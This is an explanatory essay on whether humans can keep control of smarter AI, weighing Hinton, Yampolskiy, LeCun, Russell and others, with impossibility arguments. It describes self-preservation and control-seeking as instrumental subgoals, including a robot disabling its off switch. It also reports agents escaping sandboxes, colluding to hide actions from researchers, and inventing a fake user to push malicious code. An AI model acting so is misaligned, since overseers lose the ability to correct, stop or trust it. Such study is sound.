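# Can a less intelligent species stay in control of a more intelligent AI?

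## What it would mean to control a smarter AI

The AI control problem is the question of whether and how humans could keep the ability to direct, correct and stop AI systems that exceed them in most or all mental abilities. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, doubts that they could, because he finds few examples in nature of a less intelligent system controlling a more intelligent one, as Shivaune Field reported in *'Sock puppets'* (2026). Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, argues in *On Controllability of AI* (2020) that full control of advanced AI is impossible in principle. A good precedent would weaken Hinton's doubt but not Yampolskiy's claim, which is about what is possible at all. The strength of both positions depends heavily on what "intelligent" and "control" mean.

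### Intelligence, control and alignment

In this debate, intelligence means the ability to reach goals. In 2007, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter collected some seventy definitions of the word and condensed them into an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. This definition deliberately leaves out wisdom, kindness and consciousness, and it doesn't specify which goals the agent has. A superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all mental abilities, could therefore be superb at reaching goals that people find worthless or appalling. Hinton calls the difference between "being intelligent and wanting what we want" the central difficulty.

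Control is the ability of humans to direct, correct and stop an AI system, even when it would otherwise act differently. This last condition matters most, because an AI that happens to do what people want may not be under their control, just as a passenger doesn't control a train that happens to be going where she wants. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), similarly says that humans lose control when they can no longer "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model".

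Alignment is the degree to which an AI's own aims match what people intend or value. (An AI's "aims" here are the outcomes its behavior tends to bring about, whether or not it has any inner experience.) Yampolskiy quotes a formal version by the AI researcher Gordon Worley. Take a human H, an AI A and a set of options X, and let U_H and U_A be utility functions, which give each option a number for how much H or A values it. Then A is aligned with H over X if, for every pair of options x and y in X,

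U_H(x) ≤ U_H(y) implies U_A(x) ≤ U_A(y).

Under this formula, an AI is aligned if it likes y at least as much as x whenever the human does. The formula compares their rankings and has no term for a command, a veto or an off switch, so an AI can be aligned without being under human control.

An AI can be aligned without being controlled. Suppose one runs a country's power grid and aims at exactly the steady, cheap supply that the residents want, but has become so integrated into the grid that nobody can override it. The residents are well served, but they have no remedy if its aims drift or if they change their minds. It is also possible to control an AI that isn't aligned. Suppose another AI answers engineering questions on a computer with no network connection. It would send copies of itself elsewhere if it could, but an operator reads every answer and can cut the power, so everyone's safety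 depends on it staying isolated.

People can also lose control without an AI gaining it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that enough disruption can by itself leave humans unable to steer. For example, many malfunctioning trading programs could produce a market that neither people nor the programs direct.

### "Please stop the car!"

Yampolskiy distinguishes four kinds of control with the example of a passenger who tells a self-driving car, "Please stop the car!" The car's response depends on how much its software decides for itself.

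| Kind of control | What the car does | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit | Stops at once, even in the middle of a highway | The passenger; the car carries out the literal words |
| Implicit | Stops at the first safe place, perhaps the shoulder | The passenger decides that the car stops, and the car decides where |
| Aligned | Infers that the passenger probably needs a restroom and pulls in at the next rest stop | The passenger has the wish; the car decides what the wish is and how to meet it |
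| Delegated | Waits for no order and stops at a gym, because a workout would do the passenger good | The car |

In 2020, Yampolskiy gave Siri as an example of explicit control. Assistants built on large language models now routinely infer the intention behind a request, which puts them nearer the middle of the table.

Yampolskiy sees a trade-off between control and safety in these cases. Literal obedience keeps the human in charge, but humans give ambiguous, contradictory and sometimes malicious orders. Delegation might keep the human safe, but the human no longer decides anything. Implicit and aligned control give up some control and some safety, and guarantee neither. In *The Uncontrollability of AI*, a shorter version of the argument published by Daily Philosophy, Yampolskiy concludes that humanity living beside advanced AI can be "protected or respected, but not both".

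The table, however, sorts systems by how freely they interpret an order, and a system that interprets freely can still accept being overruled. While the car is heading for the rest stop, the passenger might shout, "No, here, I smell smoke!" She was in control all along if the car then pulls over, but not if it drives on, because control in this sense means being able to correct it. Even the car bound for the gym is under control if the passenger can send it home with one word. Researchers use the term corrigibility for accepting correction and shutdown without resisting or evading them. Whether anyone can build it into a very capable system is a separate problem.

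Yampolskiy answers that a passenger who can always overrule the car can also order it into a crowd, so an override brings back the danger that letting the car interpret orders was meant to remove. This shows that nobody can have complete control and complete safety together, which is also true of ordinary cars, but it leaves open whether people could have enough of both.

### Bostrom's framing and its forerunners

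The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the control problem in *Superintelligence* (2014) and shaped much of how it is now understood. He treated it as a case of the principal–agent problem, in which a principal delegates a task to an agent who is often better informed and may have other interests, as shareholders do with a manager. The people who pay for an AI project face the usual form of this problem with the developers they hire, and the developers face a new form of it with the AI. Bostrom argued that developers cannot decide whether to trust a system just by watching how it behaves while it is weak, because a system with hostile aims would have reason to behave well until it was strong enough to act on them.

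Bostrom divided the possible ways to control a smarter AI into two groups. Capability control limits what an AI is able to do. It includes confining the system, withholding resources or information, giving it incentives to cooperate, and installing tripwires, which are automatic checks that shut the system down at signs of danger. Motivation selection shapes an AI's goals so that it does not try to do harm. Developers might write rules or goals into it directly, restrict it to modest ambitions, enhance a system whose motives are already acceptable, or have it work out what people would wish for after long and careful thought.

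These families map onto the distinction between control and alignment. Confinement and off switches are meant to give control over an AI that may not be aligned, but only for as long as they work against a system smarter than the people who built them. Yampolskiy reports general agreement that they are temporary measures at best. Motivation selection is meant to produce alignment, and it gives control as well only if the AI wants to accept correction. He also thinks developers will probably have to add motivation selection during design, since after deployment it may be too late.

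An AI might need restraining even if nobody gave it a hostile goal. The usual explanation is that it would pursue instrumental subgoals, which help with almost any goal. For example, a system generally achieves more with more resources, and it achieves nothing once it is switched off. Hinton expects a smart AI to develop two such subgoals very quickly, staying alive and getting more control (Fortune, 2025). Tom Everitt and Hutter accept that controlling a much more intelligent system against its will may be nearly impossible, but they argue that humans have an advantage because they decide the system's goals. How reliably developers can do this is an empirical question, because training does not always instill the goal they intended.

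The worry is much older than Bostrom's name for it. In Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872), a people have destroyed their machines for fear that machines would evolve into their masters. Alan Turing cited the novel in a piece published after his death, in which he wrote that machines might one day take control. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) points out that machines never take control in the novel itself. Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, warned in 1960 that people who start a machine they cannot easily interrupt had better be sure that its purpose is the one they really want. Five years later the statistician I. J. Good described an "ultraintelligent" machine that could design still better machines. He wrote that it would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". People discuss these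 questions today on the Reddit forum r/ControlProblem.

### Three questions that people run together

People who argue about whether humans could control a smarter AI often mix up three questions: how much smarter the AI is, how certain control must be, and who would control it.

The capability gap is how far the overseen system exceeds its overseer in ability. Yampolskiy describes a range from a tic-tac-toe program, whose code a person can verify completely, to a superintelligence that keeps improving itself. He focuses on the superintelligence, reasoning that a solution for it would cover all the easier cases. This is a reasonable way to look for a solution but a weaker way to establish impossibility, because showing that a superintelligence can't be controlled would tell us little about an AI that is only somewhat better than its overseers.

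Yampolskiy requires complete certainty that an AI is safe. Where human existence is at stake, he writes, "there is no such thing as partial safety", so making AI safer is not enough. Engineers do not hold aircraft or vaccines to that standard. But investigators can study a crashed aircraft and improve the next one, whereas losing control of a superintelligence might leave nobody able to learn from the mistake. The size and permanence of the possible loss justify asking for more certainty than usual, but they do not make a small risk a certainty. The word "impossible" is also ambiguous. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to work on the problem, distinguishes a mathematical proof of impossibility from "I can't see any way to do that", and says he had always meant the second.

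Societies, rather than individuals, control nuclear power stations and central banks. They use laws, instruments and specialists who check each other's work, and in future they could also use AI systems to check other AI systems, an approach known as scalable oversight. Hinton's comparison to a five-year-old supervising a very tough adult leaves this out, because it sets one individual against another. But the number of AIs to control grows too. Yampolskiy cites a "global" version of the control problem, in which a single uncontrolled system anywhere counts as failure, and he expects many AIs to be harder to make safe than one.

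One can therefore believe both that no unaided person can be certain of controlling a vastly more intelligent AI and that a well-organized society would probably keep a moderately more intelligent one in check. In much of the public debate, one side asserts the first claim while the other defends the second, though the two are compatible.

### How opinion divides

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, defines loss of control as one or more general-purpose AI systems operating outside anyone's control, where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. A chatbot that ignores an instruction does not qualify. Loss of control would require AI systems capable of undermining control, a propensity to use that capability harmfully, and a deployment that gives them the opportunity. The report concentrates on this active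 form rather than a passive form, in which people come to rely on AI so heavily that they gradually lose control. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* counts both as loss of control. Bengio and his colleagues found that expert views on the likelihood of such scenarios range from considering them implausible to taking human extinction seriously as an outcome.

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts about control. Only 35% agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", while 51% agreed that drives toward self-preservation and control will emerge spontaneously in sufficiently advanced AIs. Respondents who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to believe it could be turned off, to think catastrophic risks were overstated and to want advanced AI sooner. Those who saw it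 as an uncontrollable agent tended to expect the self-preservation drives and to prioritize safety research. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), safety researchers rated the statement about turning AIs off 1.29 on average, compared with 2.93 for academics and 2.71 for people in industry.

The least concerned respondents were also the least familiar with ideas such as instrumental convergence, the thesis that advanced AIs will tend toward the same instrumental subgoals. About 63% of all respondents had never heard of it or knew it only by name. Field takes this as a sign that safety researchers need to explain their concepts better, but people who already worry may also be the ones who seek out the literature. The sample is small. About one in ten of those invited replied, and safety researchers made up only 9% of the respondents, many of them recruited through a single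 fellowship. The survey also predates the AI systems of late 2025 and 2026.

In a much larger 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, 1,321 answered a question about the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), so a minority with high estimates pulled the average up. When researchers at University College London asked AI researchers what worried them most, only 3% named out-of-control AI that threatens human existence, according to RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* These results are compatible, because a person can put a 5% chance on catastrophe and still worry more about misinformation this year.

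The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, surveyed 111 national security professionals for *AI and the Future of National Security*, launched in September 2026. The institute's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* reports that a third of them expected AI to be operating beyond human control within ten years, with no way to regain it. Paul Christiano, who helped develop the technique of training AI models on people's ratings of their answers, said at the Hinton Lectures in November 2026 that he sees a high risk of an AI takeover within three years.

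Some AI ethics scholars reject the question as a distraction. Critics in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* argue that speculation about the future draws research and regulation away from the discrimination, loss of privacy and labor rights violations that AI already causes.

In an October 2026 poll by the Associated Press and the research organization NORC, about eight in ten American adults thought it extremely or very important that the government ensure AI stays under human control, and 64% thought AI was developing too fast, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). A week earlier, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) had found that 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. But when Quinnipiac asked which concerned them more, 33% chose autonomous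 AI agents and 52% chose humans who use AI to do harm, which people can do only if they have enough control over the AI.

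## Does the more intelligent party always end up in charge?

Hinton's doubt rests on an argument from precedent, which has three premises:

1. The more intelligent party nearly always controls the less intelligent one.
2. AI will be the more intelligent party.
3. Humans and AI will resemble the earlier cases in the ways that matter.

If all three hold, AI will probably end up controlling people. The argument generalizes from past cases, so one exception wouldn't refute it. It fails if exceptions are common, or if AI will lack whatever gave the smarter party control in the past.

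In August 2025, Hinton told the Ai4 conference in Las Vegas that a baby controlling its mother is "the only model we have" of a less intelligent thing controlling a more intelligent one (Rogelberg, 2025, *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models*). In his November 2026 lecture, he compared a human supervising a much smarter AI to a five-year-old supervising "an extremely tough adult", and added that the difference in intelligence could be much greater. By then, according to Field, he claimed only that there are few cases of a less intelligent thing controlling a more intelligent one, which is easier to defend than saying there is just one.

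In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell describes what he calls the gorilla problem. About ten million years ago, the ancestors of today's gorillas gave rise to the lineage that became human. Gorillas are much stronger than people, but their survival now depends on what people decide about forests and hunting. This could happen without anyone hating gorillas. Russell asks whether humans could keep their supremacy and autonomy in a world with machines far more intelligent than they are.

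Human control over the fate of gorillas and other animals is nearly the only case of a more intelligent species ruling less intelligent ones. Other animals do not generally follow this pattern. Leopards, for example, prey on chimpanzees, which are more intelligent than leopards. Humans, who came to dominate the other species, had skilled hands, language and a habit of working in large groups as well as high intelligence.

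### When the less intelligent party seems to be in control

A mother gets up at night because she finds her baby's crying hard to bear. Hinton attributes this to evolution (Zhao, 2025) and has also mentioned the social pressure on mothers. Both work through what the mother wants, so the baby would lose its control if she truly wanted to stop caring for it. That control is also limited, since a baby can summon its mother but can't stop her from having it vaccinated. Pets are in much the same position. A cat can get its owner out of bed, but the owner decides whether it breeds, where it lives and when a vet puts it down.

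Parasites fit Hinton's pattern less well, because their hosts don't want to serve them. The fungus *Ophiocordyceps*, which has no brain, makes an infected ant climb a plant and clamp its jaws onto it, then grows out of the ant's body and scatters its spores. The ant cannot detect or remove the fungus. Hosts that understand what is happening do better. People have nearly eradicated the Guinea worm, which causes a burning pain that drives its victims to water, where it releases its larvae.

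Developers can also change an AI directly by rewriting its software. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, made this point in a 2019 exchange preserved as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. He expected AIs to be much easier to control than people because developers can "directly modify their intrinsic objective function". Developers keep this advantage as long as the AI cannot block or evade the change.

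LeCun also points to employers. "Most people have no problem leading groups of people who are smarter than themselves," he wrote in a post that Futurism quoted in *Yann Thoughts*. Employers keep control through wages, contracts and courts. A clever employee who wants to leave can resign, but one who tried to seize the company would face the police. She is also smarter than her employer only in some respects, and she can't copy herself. Voters control generals and economists because they elect the government, and experts who defied it would need many other people to go along with them. That control fails when an army rejects civilian rule and its soldiers obey their commanders, as in Chile in 1973.

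LeCun cites corporations as an example of "super-human and super-intelligent entities" that laws already restrain. Shareholders can use votes, auditors and courts to keep executives in check. But Enron's executives hid the company's debts until it collapsed in 2001, and although several went to prison, the shareholders never recovered most of their money. LeCun concedes that control over corporations and governments "occasionally fails", and he considers such failures a more immediate threat to humanity than AI.

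Two letters published in the Guardian in January 2025 under the title *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence has a surprising blindspot* disputed Hinton's claim that the baby is the only example of a less intelligent party controlling a more intelligent one. Rachel Withers urged people to be realistic about how much they fail to master, and George Burt discussed slavery and political oppression. Slaveholders were no more intelligent than the people they enslaved. They kept control by violence and law, and in Haiti the enslaved overthrew them. Slavery therefore shows that control doesn't require superior intelligence, but it is weaker evidence about a very large capability gap, because the two sides were equal in ability.

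In most of these cases, the more capable party doesn't want to escape control, doesn't know what is happening, or faces others of similar ability who would stop it. Whether an AI would want to escape control is therefore a central question.

### Would an AI want control?

The psychologist Steven Pinker argues that people who fear an AI takeover confuse intelligence with motivation. In Popular Science's *We're told to fear robots*, adapted from a 2018 book, he writes that human reasoning comes with a desire to dominate rivals because natural selection is competitive, and that a designed system could just as easily be altruistic. LeCun and the neuroscientist Tony Zador made the same case in Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator*, noting that orangutans are highly intelligent but largely solitary, and that the females do not seek dominance.

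Hinton agrees that intelligence and goals are separate, but he replies that an AI would seek to stay in operation and gain control as a means to its other goals, without any drive to dominate. In September 2026 he said that a "very benevolent" superintelligence would often take control from people simply because "that's the way to get stuff done" (Ma, 2026, *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*).

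Russell put the argument in mathematical form in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence*. Suppose a robot gets a reward of 1 for fetching a cup of coffee and no other reward. A human will switch it off on the way with probability p, unless the robot first presses a button that disables the human. The robot's expected reward is 1 − p if it leaves the button alone and 1 if it presses it. Pressing the button is therefore the better choice for any p above zero, and the robot needs no hatred or survival instinct to choose it.

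LeCun replied that only "unbelievably stupid" designers would leave safeguards out of the objective. Zador added that attacking people is risky, because they would retaliate. Both replies add a cost to pressing the button. Let h be a penalty that the designers attach to harming someone, and r the reward the robot expects to lose through retaliation. It then presses the button only if

p > h + r.

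A large enough penalty h solves the problem in this toy world. In the real world, the penalty would have to cover every harmful way of avoiding shutdown, including deception and methods the designers hadn't foreseen. r also shrinks as an AI gets better at escaping retaliation.

LeCun pointed out that the robot has no reason to protect itself once it has delivered the coffee. This is true of a task that ends, but an AI whose task is to keep a company profitable never finishes. He also argued, again citing orangutans, that instrumental subgoals drive behavior much more weakly than built-in objectives. A LessWrong post, *Once AI systems become more intelligent than humans*, replies that even among animals, dominance is often a means to food or mates.

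LeCun and Pinker are right that intelligence doesn't bring an evolved lust for power, but to answer Hinton they must also show that developers can reliably give AI goals that don't make resistance worthwhile. Hinton must show that real AI systems pursue goals persistently enough for these subgoals to appear, and that training won't outweigh them. Bengio suspected that the dispute was partly about acceptable risk, because LeCun and Zador seemed content with a 99.9% chance of getting the goals right and Russell did not.

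Hinton and LeCun interpret differently the events of summer 2026, when AI agents broke out of their sandboxes, the isolated environments in which developers test them. *Godfather of AI* (Egan, 2026) reports that Hinton expects smarter agents to have "more and more ability to escape control". *‘I think he’s completely deluded’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that LeCun blames leaky sandboxes. Leaks don't explain why the agents used the opening. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel told CNN that they were "just trying to complete their goals", which fits Hinton's account better than it fits the idea that machines crave power. The escapes are weaker evidence that AIs will seek lasting control, because humans had assigned those goals and in one case had told the agents to exploit a software flaw.

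### Does intelligence bring power?

An AI that sought control would still need the means to take it. The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), attribute human power to tools rather than raw intelligence, since human brains have changed little in tens of thousands of years while human power over nature has grown enormously. They conclude that people can stay in control by limiting AI's power through audits, monitoring, automatic cutoffs and "least privilege", which means giving each system only the access its task requires.

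*AI is Not Normal Technology* rejects the idea that AI is merely a new tool, and the gorilla problem suggests why this matters. Gorillas had access to the same stones and branches as early humans but never made a rifle. Intelligence allowed humans to make tools, and cooperation multiplied what they could do with them. An AI that can write software, operate machinery and coordinate with copies of itself could draw on both. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that a highly intelligent system with no access to anything has no power. People decide how much access to grant, but companies competing to automate more work have a strong incentive to grant a lot.

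Pinker argues that an AI without human cooperation would be "an impotent brain in a vat". He quotes the computer scientist Ramez Naam, who points out that an AI that designed a better chip would still need a factory, energy and materials from all over the world to make it. But an AI could buy cooperation or obtain it by deception. Field reported that in a 2026 safety test, an agent running Anthropic's Claude invented a fake user to persuade a software maintainer to accept malicious code. Running a chip factory would take far more cooperation than this, but the test shows that an AI can seek human help without its overseers' approval. Hinton thinks a superintelligence could steer people as easily as an adult bribes a three-year-old with candy (Shibu, 2025, *The ‘Godfather of AI’ Says Artificial Intelligence Needs Programming With ‘Maternal Instincts’*).

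In *We shouldn’t be scared by ‘Superintelligent AI’* (2019), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argues that a truly intelligent machine would not pursue its objectives with dangerous, inhuman literalness, because common sense, values and social judgment are inseparable parts of general intelligence. She admits that she can't prove this. Her forecast that generally intelligent AI was "many decades, if not centuries" away now looks wrong, but her argument doesn't depend on it.

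Hinton accepts part of Mitchell's argument. He says a moderately intelligent AI told to reduce carbon dioxide might decide to get rid of people, while a "really smart" one would realize that people wanted a better world for themselves. But an AI could understand what people want without caring about it, as a con artist with excellent social judgment does. Mitchell would have to show that intelligence brings good values as well as an understanding of them, and human history provides little evidence of that.

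### Institutions as a counterexample

Institutions are the best evidence against the argument from precedent, because they can restrain even people who want to escape control. The economist Robin Hanson argued in a 2009 blog post, *Prefer Law to Values*, that people should worry more about whether robots obey the law than about whether they share human values. Retirees live safely among younger, more productive people partly because the laws that protect their savings also protect everyone else's.

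In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, Hanson draws on the economics of principals and agents. Agents can earn "agency rents", gains beyond their normal pay, when the principal can't see everything they know and do. Hanson notes that economists usually model agents as perfectly rational, in effect infinitely smart, and still find that these rents are modest. He suspects that a twelve-year-old king or queen hiring people to run a kingdom would do better with more capable agents.

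Edward V of England, who became king at twelve, was less fortunate. In 1483 his uncle and official protector took the throne as Richard III, and the boy disappeared in the Tower of London. But the nobles who governed for Henry VI, who became king as a baby, handed over power when he grew up. They were rivals and had reason to stop one another from seizing the crown.

Carlier and Davidson (2020), in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?*, examined how well economists' principal-agent models fit AI. After an extensive search and conversations with contract theorists, they found only two papers in which the principal reasons less well than the agent. Most models also assume that courts enforce contracts and that the principal knows every action open to the agent. Many people fear a superintelligence because it might do something its makers had never considered, and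 these models exclude that possibility.

Carlier and Davidson don't take this as proof of danger either. Complex tasks and poor monitoring tend to raise agency rents, but competition lowers them, and developers can create a competing AI simply by copying an existing one. Hanson replied that every theory makes assumptions, and put the burden of argument on those who think AI is radically different. That demand is fair when the AI is about as capable as its principals, but it has less force for a superintelligence, because economists have hardly studied such a large gap in capability.

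In *And the AI would have got away with it too*, the AI researcher Stuart Armstrong objects that Hanson's argument works only if institutions can detect and punish abuse by powerful AIs. Carlier and Davidson think institutions could plausibly do this if the AIs are roughly as smart as humans, or if other powerful AIs do the enforcing. Otherwise, they suggest, a better comparison might be kings and national leaders killed by their own guards. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) applies the same economics to today's AI agents, treating covert pursuit of their own goals as a familiar mixture of hidden information and conflicting interests. Economists have designed many incentives for such cases, but these work only if the principal can still deliver the reward or penalty.

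In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, proposes delivering advanced AI as many separate services instead of a single all-purpose agent. Each service would do a bounded task with limited time and resources. One might design a bridge, for example, and another check the design. Together the services could do what people want from a superintelligence, though none would need long-term aims. LeCun's point about the coffee robot supports this plan, because a service whose task is about to end gains little by staying in operation.

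But customers also want agents that can complete long projects on their own, and separate systems may start working together. In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents took part in a coordinated attack on the AI company Hugging Face. Ma reports that Hinton observed that the agents had worked out how to collaborate and had conspired to hide their actions from researchers. Drexler's plan therefore requires developers to limit both what each service can do and what the services can tell one another.

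Human institutions developed among people of similar ability who needed one another. A court can restrain a billionaire because the police, the accountants and his rivals are roughly as clever as he is, and because he depends on other people for food and for the value of his money. A superintelligence that could run its own power stations and factories would need people much less. Institutions might still restrain AIs if rival AIs checked one another and all depended on humans for electricity and chips. This is a reasonable hope for AIs moderately smarter than people. If the gap were much larger, the AIs might gain more from dealing with each other than from keeping their bargains with humans.

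### Hinton's AI mother

Hinton said in August 2026 that he no longer expects humans to keep control by "just outthinking" AI. He wants developers to build AI that cares for people. Fortune (2025) quoted him as saying, "They will be the mothers, and we will be the babies." He admits that he doesn't know how developers could technically do this.

He expects the care to last, because most such AIs "won't want to get rid of the maternal instinct" if they don't want people to die. The reasoning behind instrumental subgoals helps humanity here, because an agent that cares about people has a reason to keep caring. But an AI whose idea of care was slightly wrong would have just as much reason to protect that idea from correction.

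The technology columnist Boran (2026), in *AI's 'maternal instinct' reveals a narrow view of gender roles*, calls Hinton's proposal sexist because it treats self-sacrifice as natural for women. She also cites the philosopher Paul Thagard, who argues that maternal feelings depend on chemistry and physiology that computers lack. The proposal requires only maternal behavior, so his argument isn't decisive, but it does mean developers can't count on copying a mechanism that evolution has already tested.

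Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist and longtime friend of Hinton's, disagrees and calls instead for AI that preserves human dignity and agency. Hinton prefers AI mothers to AI assistants because "you can't fire your mother", but control consists of being able to dismiss or overrule an AI. His proposal is a form of motivation selection that gives up control in return for care. Unlike children, who grow up and take charge of their own lives, humanity might remain dependent permanently. Hinton thinks people may be able to make AI benevolent "because we're still in control", so they would have to get its character right before they lost the power to change it.

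## Can it be proved that a superintelligence is uncontrollable?

Precedents can make human control of a superintelligence look likely or unlikely, but they can't show that it is impossible, which Yampolskiy tries to do by argument. In *On Controllability of AI*, he considers a superintelligence that keeps improving itself and sets out to prove that nobody can have both safety and control "with 100% certainty". By the end of the paper, he concludes more strongly that people can't permanently control a superintelligence, because no design that would let them do so exists. He made the same case in the journal version, *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), and in his 2024 book *AI: Unexplainable, Unpredictable, Uncontrollable*.

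The claim that no controllable superintelligence could exist is much stronger than the claim that we can't be completely certain of controlling one. Engineers normally work without complete certainty, but the stronger claim, if proved, would be an extraordinary discovery about every machine anyone might ever build. Yudkowsky objected that a claim of this kind covers all possible minds, so a single counterexample would refute it.

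Yampolskiy also points out that nobody has proved the control problem solvable. He puts the burden of proof on those who think it is, and his publisher, announcing his book *There is no Proof that AI can be Controlled*, adds that nobody should develop the technology without such a proof. This is reasonable as a rule of caution, since drug companies also have to show that a product is safe before they sell it. But the lack of a proof that people can control AI doesn't prove that they can't. Christiano, whom Yampolskiy quotes, thinks early failures to solve a problem are weak evidence of its difficulty unless they produce a proof of impossibility.

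### The order "Disobey!"

Yampolskiy's own proof goes through the four kinds of control he illustrated with the self-driving car. For explicit control, in which the AI takes orders literally, he imagines someone giving it the order "Disobey!" If the AI obeys, it has to disobey, and if it disobeys, it has also failed to follow an order. He modeled this on the liar paradox ("This sentence is false") and on Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which uses a similar self-referring sentence to show that a given set of axioms can't settle every mathematical statement.

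The paradox shows that no agent, whatever its intelligence, can comply with every order a person might give. Soldiers can't comply with "Disobey!", yet armies keep discipline. In *Position* (2026), the test is whether people can halt, constrain or redirect a system when necessary, and the paradox doesn't rule out any of these. The order "Stop!" contains no contradiction, and a machine that always obeys it is under control in this sense, however it responds to "Disobey!" It could report an error, as a calculator does when someone divides by zero.

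Under delegated control the AI decides everything, so people have no control by definition, and Yampolskiy has to show that they are also unsafe. He considers Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI should carry out "our wish if we knew more, thought faster" and were more like the people we wished we were. The AI would serve this improved humanity, which would be many steps removed from present-day humanity and might have values that people today would find alien. The improved humanity might even decide that having children is wrong and let the species die out.

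This is a fair objection to Yudkowsky's proposal, but Yampolskiy draws a much wider conclusion from it. He says that a superintelligent adviser must have different values from ours to be useful, and that any difference in values leaves us unsafe. But a doctor can want exactly the same thing as her patient, a working knee, and still be useful because she knows more about knees.

Yampolskiy gives no separate proof for implicit and aligned control, which he treats as compromises between these two extremes. His argument supports the modest claim that complete safety and complete control can't go together. It doesn't rule out a superintelligence that reliably stops when people tell it to, so it doesn't show that control is impossible.

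### A perfect harm-checker

Computer science offers a stronger argument. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, imagine an ideal safeguard: a checker that reads any program and its input, always gives an answer, and is always right about whether running the program would harm people. They prove that no such checker can exist. The proof uses a program that takes any other program T and any input I:

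```
def halt_harm(T, I):
    run(T, I)         # run program T on input I
    harm_humans()     # then do something harmful
```

The program halt_harm runs another program, T, and then runs a line that harms people. T itself harms nobody, because it has no contact with the outside world, and if it runs forever, halt_harm never reaches the harmful line. halt_harm is therefore harmful exactly when T finishes, so we could use a perfect harm-checker to find out whether any given program will ever finish. This is the halting problem, and Turing proved in 1936 that no program can solve it.

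Turing's proof resembles the "Disobey!" paradox, but it does prove its conclusion. Suppose a program could always predict whether any other program will finish. Someone could then write a program that runs this predictor on itself, then runs forever if it is predicted to finish and stops if it is predicted to run forever. The prediction is wrong either way, so a perfect predictor can't exist.

Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, gives the example of a program that checks the even numbers above 2 one by one and opens a safe if it finds one that isn't the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture, which nobody has proved or refuted, is that no such number exists. To certify that the safe will stay shut, an inspector would have to prove the conjecture. Watching the program run could show that it opens the safe, but could never prove that it won't. Pérez-Acle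 shows that for prohibitions in general, a gatekeeper who watches for long enough can catch every violation but can't clear every harmless program.

Alfonseca and colleagues extend the argument from programs to superintelligence by assuming that a superintelligence can run any program, with the state of the world as input. Checking the superintelligence would then mean checking every program.

### Choosing which program to build

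Within weeks, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge published *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), which points out that the theorem is about arbitrary programs, whereas engineers study particular ones. No procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but mathematicians have proved Pythagoras' theorem. Likewise, a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops is easy to predict, and engineers have formally verified far more complicated software, including an operating system. CSER also rejects the added assumption, because an AI could outdo people at every task they face without running arbitrary programs, and its developers could build it not to.

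Alfonseca and colleagues had anticipated this. Formal verification works only for narrow classes of programs, such as those that schedule trains, and they think an AI that could help with epidemics or climate change would have to be much more general. There is some support for their view in today's AI agents, which routinely write and run new code. But developers can limit how long that code runs and what it can access.

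A guard also doesn't have to be right about every program, because it could refuse to run any program it can't prove harmless. It would reject some harmless programs, perhaps including the one that tests Goldbach's conjecture, but it would never run a harmful one. The theorem doesn't rule this out, though someone would still have to define "harm" precisely enough for a computer to check. Alfonseca and colleagues accept that an approximate checker's error rate could be arbitrarily small, though not zero.

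Yampolskiy agrees that in theory developers can choose which program to build. He quotes Russell, who says we would be "toast" if we were instead handed a superintelligence and had to work out how to control it. But Yampolskiy expects developers to choose badly. About 10,000 people attend NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and up to 100 of them go to a safety workshop there. He calculates that even if each safety researcher were ten times as productive as other researchers, there would be about a 9% chance that the first general AI came from people who had designed it for safety, and a 91% chance that it was an essentially arbitrary program.

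This is a forecast about the AI industry rather than a proof of impossibility. Conference attendance is a poor basis for it because a few large companies build the most capable systems. Yampolskiy's point about neural networks is stronger. Developers train these systems instead of writing them line by line, so they know much less about the result than the engineers who verified an operating system knew about their code.

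*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024; published in Scientific Reports in 2025) describes how developers could build an AI whose safety can be checked. They would start with components they have proved safe and combine them only in ways that preserve the proof. They would also ensure that the system always halts. An ordinary neural network already halts after computing each output, because it has a fixed number of layers and performs a fixed number of calculations.

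If the network's input is L bits long, there are 2^L possible inputs, and a checker could in principle try them all. But even if the input were only 100 bits long, a computer that checked a billion inputs a second would need about 40 trillion years. Melo and colleagues therefore suggest a filter that examines each output as it appears and replaces any it rejects with a harmless default. The filter guarantees safe outputs only if its designers have correctly specified which outputs are safe, which is the main difficulty.

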